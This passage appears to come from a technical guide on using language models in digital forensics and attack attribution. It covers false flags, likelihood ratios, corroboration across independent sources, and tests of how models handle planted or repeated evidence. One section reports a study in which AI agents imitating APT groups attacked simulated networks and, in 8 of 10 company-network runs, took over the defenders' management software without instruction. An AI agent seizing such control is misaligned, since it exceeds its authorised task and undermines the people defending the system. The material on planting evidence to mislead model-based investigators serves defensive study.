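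Meng and colleagues also found that models treat the use of a tool linked to a known group as proof that the group was responsible. In one case, a model attributed a series of thefts to the group Silence because of a program called Truebot, although later evidence pointed only to a different group, Cl0p. An attacker who wants to frame another group can exploit this by using the tool that public reports most often link to that group.

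One remedy they tested changes details that should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, and asks the model again. The consistency score is the share of altered versions that produce the original answer:

consistency = (versions with the same answer) / (all altered versions)

A low score suggests that the model is relying on irrelevant details. Combining the answers across versions raised F1 on the false-flag task by 0.068 to 0.115. However, the method leaves the attacker's tools and techniques unchanged because it treats them as the real basis for an attribution. A model that relies on a planted tool could therefore give the same wrong answer every time and appear perfectly consistent. For the example case, the team should also run the model without the strings. If the model then no longer names group A, its attribution depended on the strings, which were the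 easiest clue to copy.

### AI agents that imitate known groups

Methods used to be harder to copy than strings, because an imitator had to carry out a whole intrusion in another group's style. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents make this easy. They told agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to act as APT28, APT29, APT41, Sandworm or Lazarus, using MITRE's public descriptions of each group. Over 20 runs, the agents attacked two simulated networks, a company's and one modelled on military infrastructure, while another AI agent defended them.

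All the agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords, regardless of the group they were imitating. They rarely got further in the military network, but they broke into the company network every time, and some differences appeared later. For instance, the APT28 agents logged in with stolen password hashes, while the APT41 agents intercepted passwords as people entered them. But in 8 of those 10 runs, the agents also took over the defenders' management software, which none of the descriptions had told them to do.

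In the company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in MITRE's profile of the assigned group. This evidence is too weak to support Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that almost anybody can now stage a plausible false flag. Many groups use the same techniques, so an agent imitating Lazarus might match APT29's profile nearly as well, and the reported percentages cover only each agent's match with its assigned group. The agents also used no custom malware and didn't try to hide their traces, and nobody asked analysts to identify the group.

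The study better supports the narrower conclusion that, early in an attack, an agent's methods may reveal more about the agent than about the person running it. Investigators should not treat scanning followed by password guessing as a sign of any particular group. All the attacks used one model, so other agents may behave differently.

### When a model already knows the case

Many articles have covered Olympic Destroyer since 2018, so a model given its forged header may name Sandworm from training data without detecting that the header and the code disagree. A correct answer on a famous case is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one. Testing only on recent reports, as Rani and Shukla did, removes most of the advantage of memorization, but the tests go out of date with each new generation of models.

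A model may recognise an old case even after its names, dates and file hashes have been changed, so a better test would use new programs. Researchers could build a harmless program, add one group's strings to half the copies, and ask the model who wrote each one. For most copies, the right answer would be "unknown". The test should also include genuine programs from known groups, since a model that has read about many false flags may suspect them where there are none.

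Searching old reports creates a related problem, because an imitator can read the same reports as the model and copy the features they describe. The better the imitator has studied them, the more closely the new attack will match the search results. Investigators should therefore give more weight to features of a group's work that nobody had published before the attack.

### What the copied strings are worth

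Suppose the investigators in the example case consider only two explanations, that group A was responsible or that somebody imitated it, and initially treat them as equally likely. Suppose also that 60% of A's programs contain these strings and that 50% of imitators would include them. The figures are close because the strings are public and imitators have good reason to use them.

Next, suppose the investigators find a header like the one in Olympic Destroyer, which matches A's older malware but not the program that contains it. A might have such a header in 2% of its programs, perhaps because it wanted to look like the victim of a clumsy frame-up. Imitators might have one in 40%, which makes the finding 20 times likelier if somebody imitated A. Applied to 1,000 cases, these figures give:

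| What the investigators know | Cases where A was responsible | Cases with an imitator | Probability that it was A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The program contains A's strings | 300 | 250 | 55% |
| Its header also contradicts its code | 6 | 100 | 6% |

The header greatly changes the estimate because it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. The strings barely change the estimate, even though they look like the most direct evidence of authorship.

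All these inputs are invented, so the investigators should test how much the result depends on them. If the header were only 5 times more likely if an imitator was responsible, the probability that A was responsible would be 19%. Starting odds of 9 to 1 in A's favour may also be more realistic than equal odds, because most attacks that resemble a group's work probably come from that group. With those odds and the original factor of 20, the probability would be 35%, too high to rule A out.

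Investigators can count how many of A's known programs contain the strings, provided they did not use the strings to decide which programs were A's. Estimating what imitators do is much harder, because researchers know of few false flags and have presumably missed the best ones. A team can also check its past estimates by seeing, for example, whether about 80% of the attributions it gave a probability of 80% turned out to be right. But independent confirmation may take years or never arrive. An official answer on Olympic Destroyer took more than two and a half years.

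The calculation also leaves out every other explanation, such as an unrelated criminal buying or reusing A's code with no intention of framing anyone. Even with a 94% probability that an imitator was responsible, investigators would not know who the imitator was.

### Counting one clue twice

If the program contained ten of A's strings instead of one, the evidence against A would be only slightly stronger, because somebody who copies one string from a published program can easily copy the other nine. Treating each string as independent evidence with the same ratio of 0.6 to 0.5 would overstate the odds that A was responsible, putting them at 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

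For two clues, E₁ and E₂, the correct calculation under an explanation H is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

The last term is the probability of the second clue given the first. If an imitator who includes one string nearly always includes the others, this term is close to 1 for an imitator, and it is probably close to 1 for A too. The second string then hardly changes the odds.

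Evidence of imitation can also be counted twice. In Olympic Destroyer, the program's header listed tools that had not built it and omitted the tools that had. One act of copying produced both clues, so an investigator should multiply the odds by 20 only once. To avoid double counting, the investigator can ask whether one decision by the intruder could have produced both clues.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

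Investigators who prefer not to invent probabilities can use *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method developed by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. It starts from a list of rival explanations, like the one suggested earlier for the ransom note. Investigators compare each finding with every explanation, then ask whether the result would change if one important finding were false or planted. For the example case, the comparison might begin like this, with the last three findings added as possibilities:

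| Finding | Group A | An imitator of A | An unrelated intruder reusing A's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings typical of A | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 41 GB sent out at night | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| If found: a header copied from A's older malware | Hard to explain | Fits | Hard to explain |
| If found: A's strings in a part of the program that never runs | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
| If found: a server A had used before, unknown to the public | Fits | Hard to explain | Hard to explain |

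Only the last three rows can help the team choose between the explanations. They can still mislead, because an outsider can gain control of another group's private servers, as Turla did.

The method is popular, but its experimental results have been weaker than that might suggest. In a small 2008 study, Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, but only in people without professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts trained in the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Correcting estimates that did not add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts substantially improved accuracy.

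These experiments tested people, so they do not show whether the method would help a language model. The table is still a useful record, because a reviewer can see which explanations the model considered and challenge individual entries. The team should not choose an explanation by counting the entries against it. That would repeat the double-counting error, because ten rows that depend on the same copied file would outweigh one strong finding.

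### When to leave the question open

Investigators should leave attribution open if every clue that favours one group is easy to copy, or if removing one doubtful clue would change the answer. They can often settle for a less specific conclusion, such as that the same people carried out two intrusions, without naming a group or a country. A false attribution can do lasting harm. Cisco Talos warned that the real attacker could later deny responsibility by citing the researchers who had blamed somebody else.

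The most urgent work can start before anyone knows the attacker's name or motive. Attribution matters more when an insurer might refuse a claim, when a law forbids paying a particular group, or when the team can use a group's known habits to search for other traces. The team can search for a suspected group's usual tools without concluding that the group was involved.

The model's instructions should allow "unknown" as a complete answer, because a model that must name a group will name one even when the evidence is weak. In the example case, it could write: "The program contains strings found in group A's published malware. Anyone with access to that malware could have copied them. No other evidence links the intrusion to A, and the author is unknown."

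## Comparing independent sources

Most artifacts in the example case have both an innocent and a malicious explanation, and studying one for longer rarely shows which is right. Investigators learn more from *corroboration*, which means checking a claim against a source that the intruder could not have falsified by the same means.

### The procedure

The comparison takes five steps:

1. *List the traces the claim should have left.* An approved backup should have a ticket, somebody who remembers approving it, and files in the company's backup storage. A model can draft this list. The team should finish it before anyone searches, so that nobody settles for whatever turns up first.
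2. *Choose sources by who could alter them.* For each source, the team notes which accounts can change its records and when those records left the intruder's reach. Sources outside the compromised machine and its accounts come first.
3. *Query the sources with code.* A saved query returns the same result each time, and a reviewer can repeat it.
4. *Record agreement, contradiction and absence separately.* Absence means that a source covers the period and contains no trace. A source that was not recording at the time shows nothing either way. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for supplying monitoring data to AI agents, likewise requires that agents can tell a healthy system from a blind spot.
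5. *Explain every contradiction before drawing a conclusion.* If three records agree and one does not, the team needs to know why. A vote of three to one would hide the record that might expose a forgery.

The innocent account of the example case depends on three claims, which the findings so far support or undermine as follows:

| Claim | Agreement | Contradiction | Absence | Not covered or not yet checked |
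|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program has been on the server since 2021 | Its standard creation time | Its file-name times and the change journal, which both show 3 June 2026 at 01:42:17 | None found | The backup from May, and any disk the program may have come from |
| The task is an approved backup | Its name and the ticket number in its description | None found | No matching ticket in the change system | The staff who run backups, the backup system's records, and similar servers |
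| The server sent 41 GB as a backup | The router's record that 41 GB left the network | None found | None found | The server's silent event log, the owner of the network address, and the backup storage |

The program's file-name times and the journal are both on the server's disk, where an administrator could alter them, so they count as one source. They are still useful evidence, because an intruder who wants a program to look old has no reason to plant a 2026 date for it. One exception would be an intruder who leaves a clumsily backdated program to draw attention away from another. As explained earlier, the program probably reached this disk on 3 June, whether somebody moved it from another volume or falsified its date. The team can therefore treat the first claim as probably false without deciding who chose the older date.

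The only support for the second claim is text that the task's creator could have written. An intruder would also have needed access to the change system to remove a ticket from it. Still, the missing ticket doesn't contradict the claim, because somebody may have recorded the approval elsewhere. If the staff who run the backups say they know nothing about the task, their answer contradicts the claim and comes from a source the intruder could not edit.

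The router supports only part of the third claim. It shows how much data left, but not that the server sent it or that it was a backup. Heinzl and Nissl work through a similar chain, in which an attacker reads a password on one machine, another process uses it to log in to a second machine, and data leave the second machine. Records can show each event, but investigators must still assume that the login used the password the attacker read, that the two clocks are accurate enough to put the reading before the login, and that the data came from the first machine. In the example case, the team should likewise break "the program sent the company's files out as a backup" into separate claims about the sender, the program, the files and the purpose.

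### What independence is worth

Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of falsifying each of three sources, and success with one makes success with the others no more likely. The chance that all three are false is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Now suppose one administrator account controls all three, and there is a 10% chance that the intruder has stolen it. With that account the intruder can falsify everything, and without it the earlier odds apply. In general, if *c* is the chance of losing the shared account, *p* the chance of falsifying one source without it, and *n* the number of sources, then

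P(all false) = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Here that gives about 0.107, more than 13 times the figure for separate sources. However many sources the team adds under the same account, the result cannot fall below 0.1. Moving just one source out of the account's reach does much more:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that every source is false |
|---|---|---|
| Three sources with nothing in common | 0.2³ | 0.008 |
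| Three sources under one account | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ | 0.107 |
| Four sources under one account | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ | 0.101 |
| Three sources, one of them outside the account | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ | 0.027 |

The inputs are invented, and few teams could estimate them well. The comparison between the rows is more useful than any single figure.

Two forensic tools that read the same file count as one source. Their agreement is evidence that neither tool misread the file, but not that the file's content is true. The same applies to an alert, a dashboard and a summary that all draw on one log record.

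Copies of a record need more care because they can be independent in one respect and not in another. If the server immediately sent its record of the 00:52 login to a log server, an intruder who later edited the record would have to alter both copies to hide the change. But if the record was false from the start, both copies are false.

Statisticians have a formula for sources that partly share their errors. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, with correlation ρ between any two of them, they are worth

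k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. With ρ = 0.6, three sources are worth about 1.4 and ten are worth about 1.6. Logs do not have normally distributed errors, so investigators cannot apply the formula directly. It does show how quickly extra sources stop helping when they can fail together.

### Rating how hard a record is to falsify

A team also needs to know how easily somebody could falsify each source on its own. The framework by Vanini and colleagues for rating tamper resistance, mentioned earlier, asks seven questions about a source. An examiner scores each from 1 to 3, where 3 means the greatest concern. In one worked example, the researchers rate a file's two creation times on a Windows computer that contains a tool for changing file dates:

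| Factor | Standard creation time | File-name creation time |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user see the source? | 1 | 1 |
| Does the user have permission to change it? | 1 | 1 |
| Is there software on the computer that can edit it? | 3 | 1 |
| Are there signs that somebody used such software? | 2 | 1 |
| Is it unencrypted? | 3 | 3 |
| Is its format easy to edit? | 3 | 2 |
| Is it structured so that a script could change it? | 2 | 2 |

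The file-name time is rated harder to falsify, which fits the earlier advice to compare the two times. But the score of 1 for editing software makes falsification look harder than it is, because an intruder can use the renaming trick described earlier to falsify file-name times without an editor.

The ratings depend heavily on who uses the computer. For example, Windows keeps a text file that records when somebody connects a new device. This file scores 3 on five of the seven questions if it is on a home computer whose user is also the administrator, but on only two if it is on a company computer whose user lacks administrator rights. Under the framework, examiners should also treat protected files as accessible if there are signs that somebody gained higher privileges. In the example case, the server would therefore lose most of the advantage of a company machine if an intruder had administrator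 rights on it.

Vanini and colleagues say that adding up the scores would be meaningless, because a 3 for visibility does not equal a 3 for permissions. They also acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and too coarse for investigations of highly skilled attackers. Windows event logs scored best of the sources on the home computer because Windows includes no program for editing them, but a skilled intruder can bring one, as the leaked tool eventlogedit showed. The worked examples leave out external sources such as network logs. A team that uses the framework should add a column for the accounts that control each source, because seven good scores do not help if one stolen password gives access to every source.

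### How models count sources

Models can mistake repetition for corroboration. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models news reports about invented people, so the models could not rely on facts from their training. When a single report made each false claim, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. When three different outlets ran identical reports, the rates rose to 71% and 90%. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none, so it was responding to the number of outlet names.

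When told that the reports were reprints of a single story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but phi4 still accepted 82% and Llama 3.2 accepted 74%. Removing the copies was more reliable. In a test with real news articles that contained inserted claims, a program passed on only one report from each group of copies. Phi4 then accepted 9% of the copied false claims, compared with 57–67% without the filter. It also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

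Newer models can weigh reports from a shared source almost perfectly if told exactly how much the reports' errors overlap. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) created 2,976 puzzles, each with two sources that made three reports apiece. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied how often reports from the same source were wrong together. They generated the puzzles from known probabilities, so they could calculate the right answer to each one. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the right answer in all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three reports that always agreed as 2.9 independent ones.

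Investigators seldom have such exact figures. When the researchers described the dependence in words instead, Opus and Sol matched the full calculation in only 319 and 435 of 998 puzzles. Some misses were unavoidable because the models no longer had all the information they needed.

A blanket instruction to count each source once can also do harm. When reports from the same source erred independently, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, which raised their typical error from almost 0 to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reports were complete repeats, the same instruction helped Haiku considerably.

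Before a model sees the records, a program should group them by which machine wrote each one and which accounts could change it. The program should give the model those groups as facts rather than let it infer them from the records, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changed how much weight models gave to evidence even when nothing confirmed that origin.

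### What an independent check added in tests

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a real investigation. Four detection tools examined recorded network traffic. Three classified it as harmless or as one of five types of attack, and the fourth classified it only as harmless or anomalous. A language model read the four reports and gave a verdict. Zhang then replaced the output of one, two or three tools with the same wrong answer. The false reports contained only plausible data, with no instructions, so they were planted claims in the sense used here.

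In another version, the system also compared the original traffic with known examples of each attack. The falsified tools could not influence this comparison. If it conflicted with the tools, either a model or a fixed rule used it to decide between the leading answers. The table gives the share of correct verdicts and counts a refusal to decide as an error:

| Falsified tools, out of four | Models without the check | Models with the check | Fixed rule with the check |
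|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 50–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 16–34% | 89–92% | 100% |
| Three | 0–8% | 84–88% | 80–83% |

Without the check, the models mostly counted how many tools supported each answer. When they refused to decide, they mentioned the conflict in 94% of their explanations, even if three of the four tools agreed. When they accepted the false answer, they mentioned how many tools supported it in 95% of their explanations. An intruder who controls most of the tools can therefore give a false answer the most support.

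The models also misread the check. In an earlier version of the system, they accepted the false answer in 307 cases where they had the comparison result. That result supported the right answer every time, but 88% of the explanations cited it as support for the wrong one. The fixed rule, given the same numbers, never made this mistake. Zhang later had the program state the result in words, such as "supports DoS", and the errors almost disappeared. Because Zhang made that change after seeing the failures, it still needs a test on new data.

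These gains are close to a best case, because the comparison with known examples was right every time by itself, and no company has a source that good. When Zhang deliberately mislabelled 5–30% of the examples, the comparison's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%, and the system began to overrule tools that were correct. It was then better to treat the comparison as a fifth vote when no more than one tool was falsified, but using the comparison to test the tools' answers was still much better when two or three were.

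The more of the other sources an intruder could control, the more an outside source should overrule them. In the example case, the intruder may control the server's file dates, task description and event log, even if all three agree. The router and the change system should carry more weight, as long as the team has checked how accurate and complete their records are.

Zhang tested small open models on data recorded in 2017, against an attacker who did not adapt. Larger models may weigh the evidence better. An intruder who changes the traffic itself could also distort the comparison, which relies on the same traffic as the tools.

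Canale measured how much the links between people, devices and services described earlier improve ordinary detection, before a language model becomes involved. With the same signals and the same limit of ten false alarms a day, the links raised the share of attacks detected from 62% to 81% among those that left traces in two or more layers of the simulated company, such as its login systems and its running software. For attacks visible in only one layer, the share rose only from 63% to 66%.

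### Linking evidence in a graph

Some researchers have a model extract facts from many records and join them in a knowledge graph, where each point is a person, address, time or program and each line is a relationship. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tested this on a copy of an Android phone made for a forensics competition. They gave 2,000 rows from the phone's databases to GPT-4. Each row had an identifier built from its device, file, table and row number, so an examiner could trace every extracted fact to its origin.

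The study's reported accuracy of 95.24% means that 40 of the 42 items the model extracted were correct. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 99%. In the finished graph, 68 of 72 relationships were valid. Some of the four errors arose because the model inferred a relationship from two details that appeared together. For example, it linked one email address to Twitter, although no log supported the link.

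The study also reports that the model found 100% of the relevant evidence, but the calculation assumes that it missed nothing. Nobody had planted false evidence on the phone for the test, so the accuracy figure measures how faithfully the model copied and linked the phone's records, not whether those records were true. Every record came from the same device, so even a correct link between two records would not be independent corroboration. If such a system were given the example server's disk, it could correctly link the scheduled task to its ticket number and make an invented approval look corroborated.

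In the study, the researchers told the model to refine each value by correcting inconsistencies. This would be risky where an intruder may have tampered with evidence, because an inconsistency may be the only sign of a forgery. In one published example, an email address in the raw data loses two letters in the refined version, which has the highest possible confidence score. This may be a misprint in the paper, but in a real case the altered address could belong to a different person. A safer system would store the original value beside the refined one and show the examiner every change.

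### Correct reasoning from false records

A graph or a detector can process its input without error and still give a false account of events. As described in the first section, Heinzl and Nissl found that 28 of 38 papers on detectors assumed the evidence was trustworthy or excluded tampering, and that none identified which conclusions would hold if the evidence had been tampered with. Of the seven papers they read on investigation agents built with language models, four also assumed that the recording system and the logs were trustworthy. They chose papers partly by citation count, so these figures describe influential research rather than every product on the market.

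Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four things that people may mean when they call a detector correct. Suppose a rule says that a large transfer is harmless if an approved backup task started it:

- *Specification:* the rule defines clearly what counts as an approved task and a large transfer.
- *Evaluation:* the software applies the rule as written.
- *Certificate:* somebody else can check the result for this particular transfer.
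- *Correspondence:* the records describe what really happened.

If an intruder invented the approval, the first three can all hold even though the conclusion is false. Only evidence of how the records were created can support correspondence. Yet none of the detectors in the audit considered in its reasoning whether a log was tamper-evident, so they gave records in such a log no more weight than records anyone could have altered.

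Some research starts from the possibility that evidence was planted. Heinzl and Nissl describe systems that weigh arguments for and against each suspect and let one argument defeat another. On data from a hacking contest, one of these systems raised the share of attacks traced to the right team from 37% to 62%, largely by ruling out some suspects before choosing among the rest.

### When comparison is not enough

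A forger who controls every source can make them agree. Heinzl and Nissl note that even a forged timeline can be consistent throughout. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes an automatic check of whether a system's measurements, logs and records of individual requests agree, and warns that sources with a common fault may agree but still be wrong. Metales and colleagues could filter out copied reports, but found no way to deal with outlets that coordinate a lie without copying each other. The best defence is to include a source that the intruder did not know about or could not reach. For the 41 GB, this source could be the internet provider's traffic records or the storage company that received the data.

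Sometimes there is only one source, as when a laptop was offline and may have nothing but its own disk. Canale ran the detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with no other logs and no tables linking accounts to people or devices. Professional testers had attacked the network during that period. Even when allowed up to 100 false alarms a day, the methods raised only one correct alert, whose evidence covered 19 of the 169 malicious logins. The other malicious logins looked like ordinary first-time use of a machine. Investigators with one source can still check it for internal contradictions, but they should describe the result as uncorroborated.

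Comparison also fails if investigators cannot tell whether two records concern the same person or machine. The company may have reassigned the network address in the router's record to another machine the next day. When Canale removed the list that linked devices to their owners, false alarms rose by 64%, because the system treated a person and that person's laptop as unrelated. Heinzl and Nissl found that none of the detectors they audited came with an explanation of how it matched an account across two machines. The list of addresses and owners is therefore evidence too, and an intruder who can edit it can make the router's record appear to implicate somebody else.

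Many contradictions have ordinary causes, such as clocks that differ, records that arrive late, and mistyped ticket numbers. If these causes produce a contradiction in 5% of comparisons, a team that makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one even if nobody tampered with anything. Models can also handle ordinary disagreement badly. Zhang's untampered tools disagreed on fewer than 1% of connections. One small model abstained on 63% of a sample of these disagreements, although simple statistical methods resolved at least 99% correctly. The team should record how often each pair of sources normally disagrees, because a contradiction that appears every week is weak evidence of an intruder.

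### Several models that agree

A second model that reads the same log is not an independent source, because it sees the same false evidence as the first. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on two sets of test questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, about double the baseline rate or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, so errors may overlap more as models improve.

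*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

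A second model from another company may still make the same errors as the first. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a reviewing model from another family shared as many errors with the original judge as one from the same family did. The combination whose errors overlapped least with the judge's improved on the judge by 10 percentage points, while the one with the most overlap improved on it by 3. The experiment tested only six combinations, so this link between overlap and improvement is only suggestive. A team can measure the overlap between its own models by running both on closed cases and counting the cases both get wrong.

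None of these three studies involved falsified evidence. Such evidence could make the overlap worse, because every model would receive the same false record. If three models read the scheduled task's description and all call the task a backup, their agreement rests on a single sentence that the intruder may have written. Giving one model access to the backup system's records would add a second source.

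## Stating a conclusion that others can check

Readers who never see the artifacts can check a conclusion only if the report shows how the investigators reached it. For each finding, the report should give:

1. *The claim*, in words no broader than the records support.
2. *The records behind it*, with their hashes and the queries that retrieved them.
3. *Who could have altered those records*, and when the records left the intruder's reach.
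4. *The rival explanations* the investigators tested, and the results.
5. *What was unavailable*, such as an expired log or a witness who did not reply.

### Separating what the records show from what they suggest

*Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) gives the sentence "There were no communications between Mr X and Mr Z" as an example of a hidden inference. It sounds like a fact, but the examiner knows only that a search found no communications. The two men may never have communicated, or the records may have been lost through accident or anti-forensics.

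Casey also describes a murder case in which a report placed the defendant's iPhone at the scene at the time of the killing, based on a location record. But the record gave only a circle with a radius of 43 metres, centred two doors away, and its entry and exit times could be anywhere from three minutes to an hour late.

Heather Barnhart, a forensic examiner at SANS, gives another example in Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026). Investigators believed that a woman had planned a house fire eight months in advance because a note containing her children's obituary had a creation date from that time. Barnhart created a test note and concluded that the date could not establish what the original note contained that day, since it might have begun as a shopping list. Two forensic tools displayed the same date beside the same text, so comparing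 them did not reveal the problem.

Expressions of doubt should be specific. Casey advises against phrases such as "seems to be" and "could be" because they do not tell the reader how strong the evidence is. When Breitinger and colleagues tested attacks on models, they counted a model's statement as a warning only if it was specific enough to lead the examiner to the error. By that standard, "the 2021 date conflicts with the change journal" would count as a warning, but "the timestamps may be unreliable" would not.

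### Two ways to express the strength of evidence

Casey's certainty scale, or C-Scale, rates the evidence for each hypothesis by how hard the sources are to falsify and how well they agree:

| Level | Evidence in light of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts |
| C1 | Highly questionable |
| C2 | One source that is not difficult to falsify |
| C3 | Harder to falsify, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies |
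| C4 | Much harder to falsify, with agreement between independent sources |
| C5 | Very hard to falsify, with strong agreement between independent sources and only small uncertainties, such as clock error |
| C6 | Tamper-proof or tamper-evident, and unquestionable |

In the example case, the program's 2021 creation date would by itself be C2 evidence that the program was old. The file-name times and change journal conflict with that date, which lowers it to C1. The router's record is harder to place on the scale. If write-once storage protects it, it is very hard to falsify, but it is still only one source, so it does not fit C4 or C5.

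The C6 description also needs care, because a statement in an intact tamper-evident log can still be false.

The other way is to give the *likelihood ratio*, which the earlier ticket calculation used to compare two explanations. The search in that example found no ticket for 99% of attacks and 10% of honest jobs, which gives a ratio of 9.9. The investigators could write that a missing ticket is about ten times as probable if the task is malicious as if it is honest. Concluding from this ratio alone that the task is ten times as likely to be malicious as honest would be a mistake called *transposing the conditional*. Only 2% of the alerts in that example were attacks, so a task without a ticket still had about an 83% chance of being honest.

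Researchers disagree about whether such numbers suit digital evidence. In 2020, Graeme Horsman argued that investigators should stop trying to quantify uncertainty, because they lack data on how often different actions leave the same trace and any figure would be arbitrary. Horsman proposed verbal descriptors of certainty instead. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, replied that probability measures a person's uncertainty about a single event and does not require frequency data.

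They also object that anyone using Horsman's descriptors is giving an opinion on whether the proposition itself is true. Such an opinion may suit an investigator deciding what to do next, but they consider it unsuitable for an expert evaluating evidence for a trial. The probability that somebody is guilty depends on all the evidence, and the expert has examined only part of it.

Horsman's concern about arbitrary figures is still reasonable, because the answer in the attribution example depended heavily on invented inputs. Investigators who use numbers should show the inputs and a plausible range. If they have no inputs they can defend, they can say which explanation the finding favours and why.

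The C-Scale is more useful for judging how easily an intruder could have falsified the evidence, while the likelihood ratio is more useful for comparing explanations. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Wahab propose combining the scale with Bayesian reasoning in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*. Casey notes that numbers are more precise but that judges and other non-specialists understand words better. Investigators who use a verbal scale should copy its wording exactly, so that each phrase means the same thing in every report.

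### Why a model's confidence is not enough

If a model reports 95% confidence that the scheduled task is a backup, that figure does not show who could have written the task's description or how often an attack would produce the same description. Murthy and Sanneman, in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust*, argue more generally that such measures cover only one dimension of trust.

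A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated on genuine records and still be wrong when an intruder plants evidence. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence on genuine records. If an intruder plants a false claim in one case in ten, and the model is right in only 20% of those cases but remains just as confident, its overall accuracy falls to 87.5%. In the cases with planted evidence, the reported confidence overstates the model's accuracy by 75 percentage points, and readers can't tell from the reported confidence which cases those are.

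Breitinger and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as a hypothesis to verify. An investigator should be able to remove the confidence score from the report without weakening the finding.

### A catalogue of what can go wrong

An investigator can overlook a weakness in a technique because nobody on the team has encountered it. *SOLVE-IT* (Hargreaves, van Beek and Casey, 2025) presents a public catalogue that addresses this problem. The catalogue follows the design of MITRE's ATT&CK but lists investigators' techniques instead of intruders'. It groups techniques by objective, such as acquiring data, and links each one to its possible weaknesses and ways to reduce them.

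The first version of the SOLVE-IT catalogue, from March 2025, contained 104 techniques under 17 objectives, with 156 weaknesses and 108 mitigations. Only 33 of the techniques had detailed entries. The catalogue sorts errors into incompleteness, misinterpretation and several kinds of inaccuracy, such as reporting something that does not exist or linking a trace to the wrong thing. Casey (2025), in *Latest release of SOLVE-IT*, announced a version in September that language models can query directly.

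One entry covers the use of a model to question case data. When Breitinger and colleagues examined it in 2026, it listed 34 weaknesses, but none covered evidence that somebody had altered before collection to manipulate the model. They added four, all of which involve prompt injection. A planted claim that contains no instruction therefore still needs an entry of its own. A team could write one now:

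- *Weakness:* the model accepts a false statement in the evidence and reports a wrong conclusion.
- *Mitigations:* compare the statement with a source outside the intruder's reach, and test the process with planted claims.

The team should go through the relevant entries before it writes the report and note which mitigations it used. Reviewing the finished report is not a substitute because, as Hargreaves and colleagues point out, a peer reviewer cannot repair an investigation in which someone overlooked the relevant traces earlier. The reviewer therefore also needs the model's search history, including the searches that returned nothing.

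### The two SANS frameworks

In 2026, the SANS Institute released separate frameworks for using AI in digital forensics and in incident response, both available by early September according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026). It based the forensics framework on guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) and the incident response framework on version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

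The forensic framework divides an investigation into identification, collection and preservation, triage, examination and analysis, validation, and reporting. Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks* explains that the framework rates AI use as "AI recommended", "AI optional" or "AI never". In the June interview, before the release, Barnhart said that AI was "recommended" for triage and "never" for validation. She also ruled out letting AI decide who was responsible. Agreement between several models would not count as validation.

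The "recommended" rating for triage could mislead someone who has seen how many attacks models dismiss at that stage. Barnhart means only that a model could help investigators find somewhere to start, for example by helping to identify which of 40 laptops somebody had used to visit a particular website. That is much safer than letting the model close alerts without limits. Sleuth Kit Labs, which sells forensic software, adds that triage combines several operations, such as reading an unfamiliar file format and scoring its relevance, and that each needs a different check.

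*Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation*, an October 2026 article by SANS in The Hacker News, recommends beginning validation at the source file. If a model's output attributes browsing history to Chrome's database, the examiner should open that database and confirm that the history is there. The examiner's report should name any forensic product with built-in AI and give the exact version of any general-purpose model. One examiner testified two years after an investigation, when the available tools had improved greatly. Opposing lawyers could have exploited the difference if there had been no record of what tools existed at the time of the investigation.

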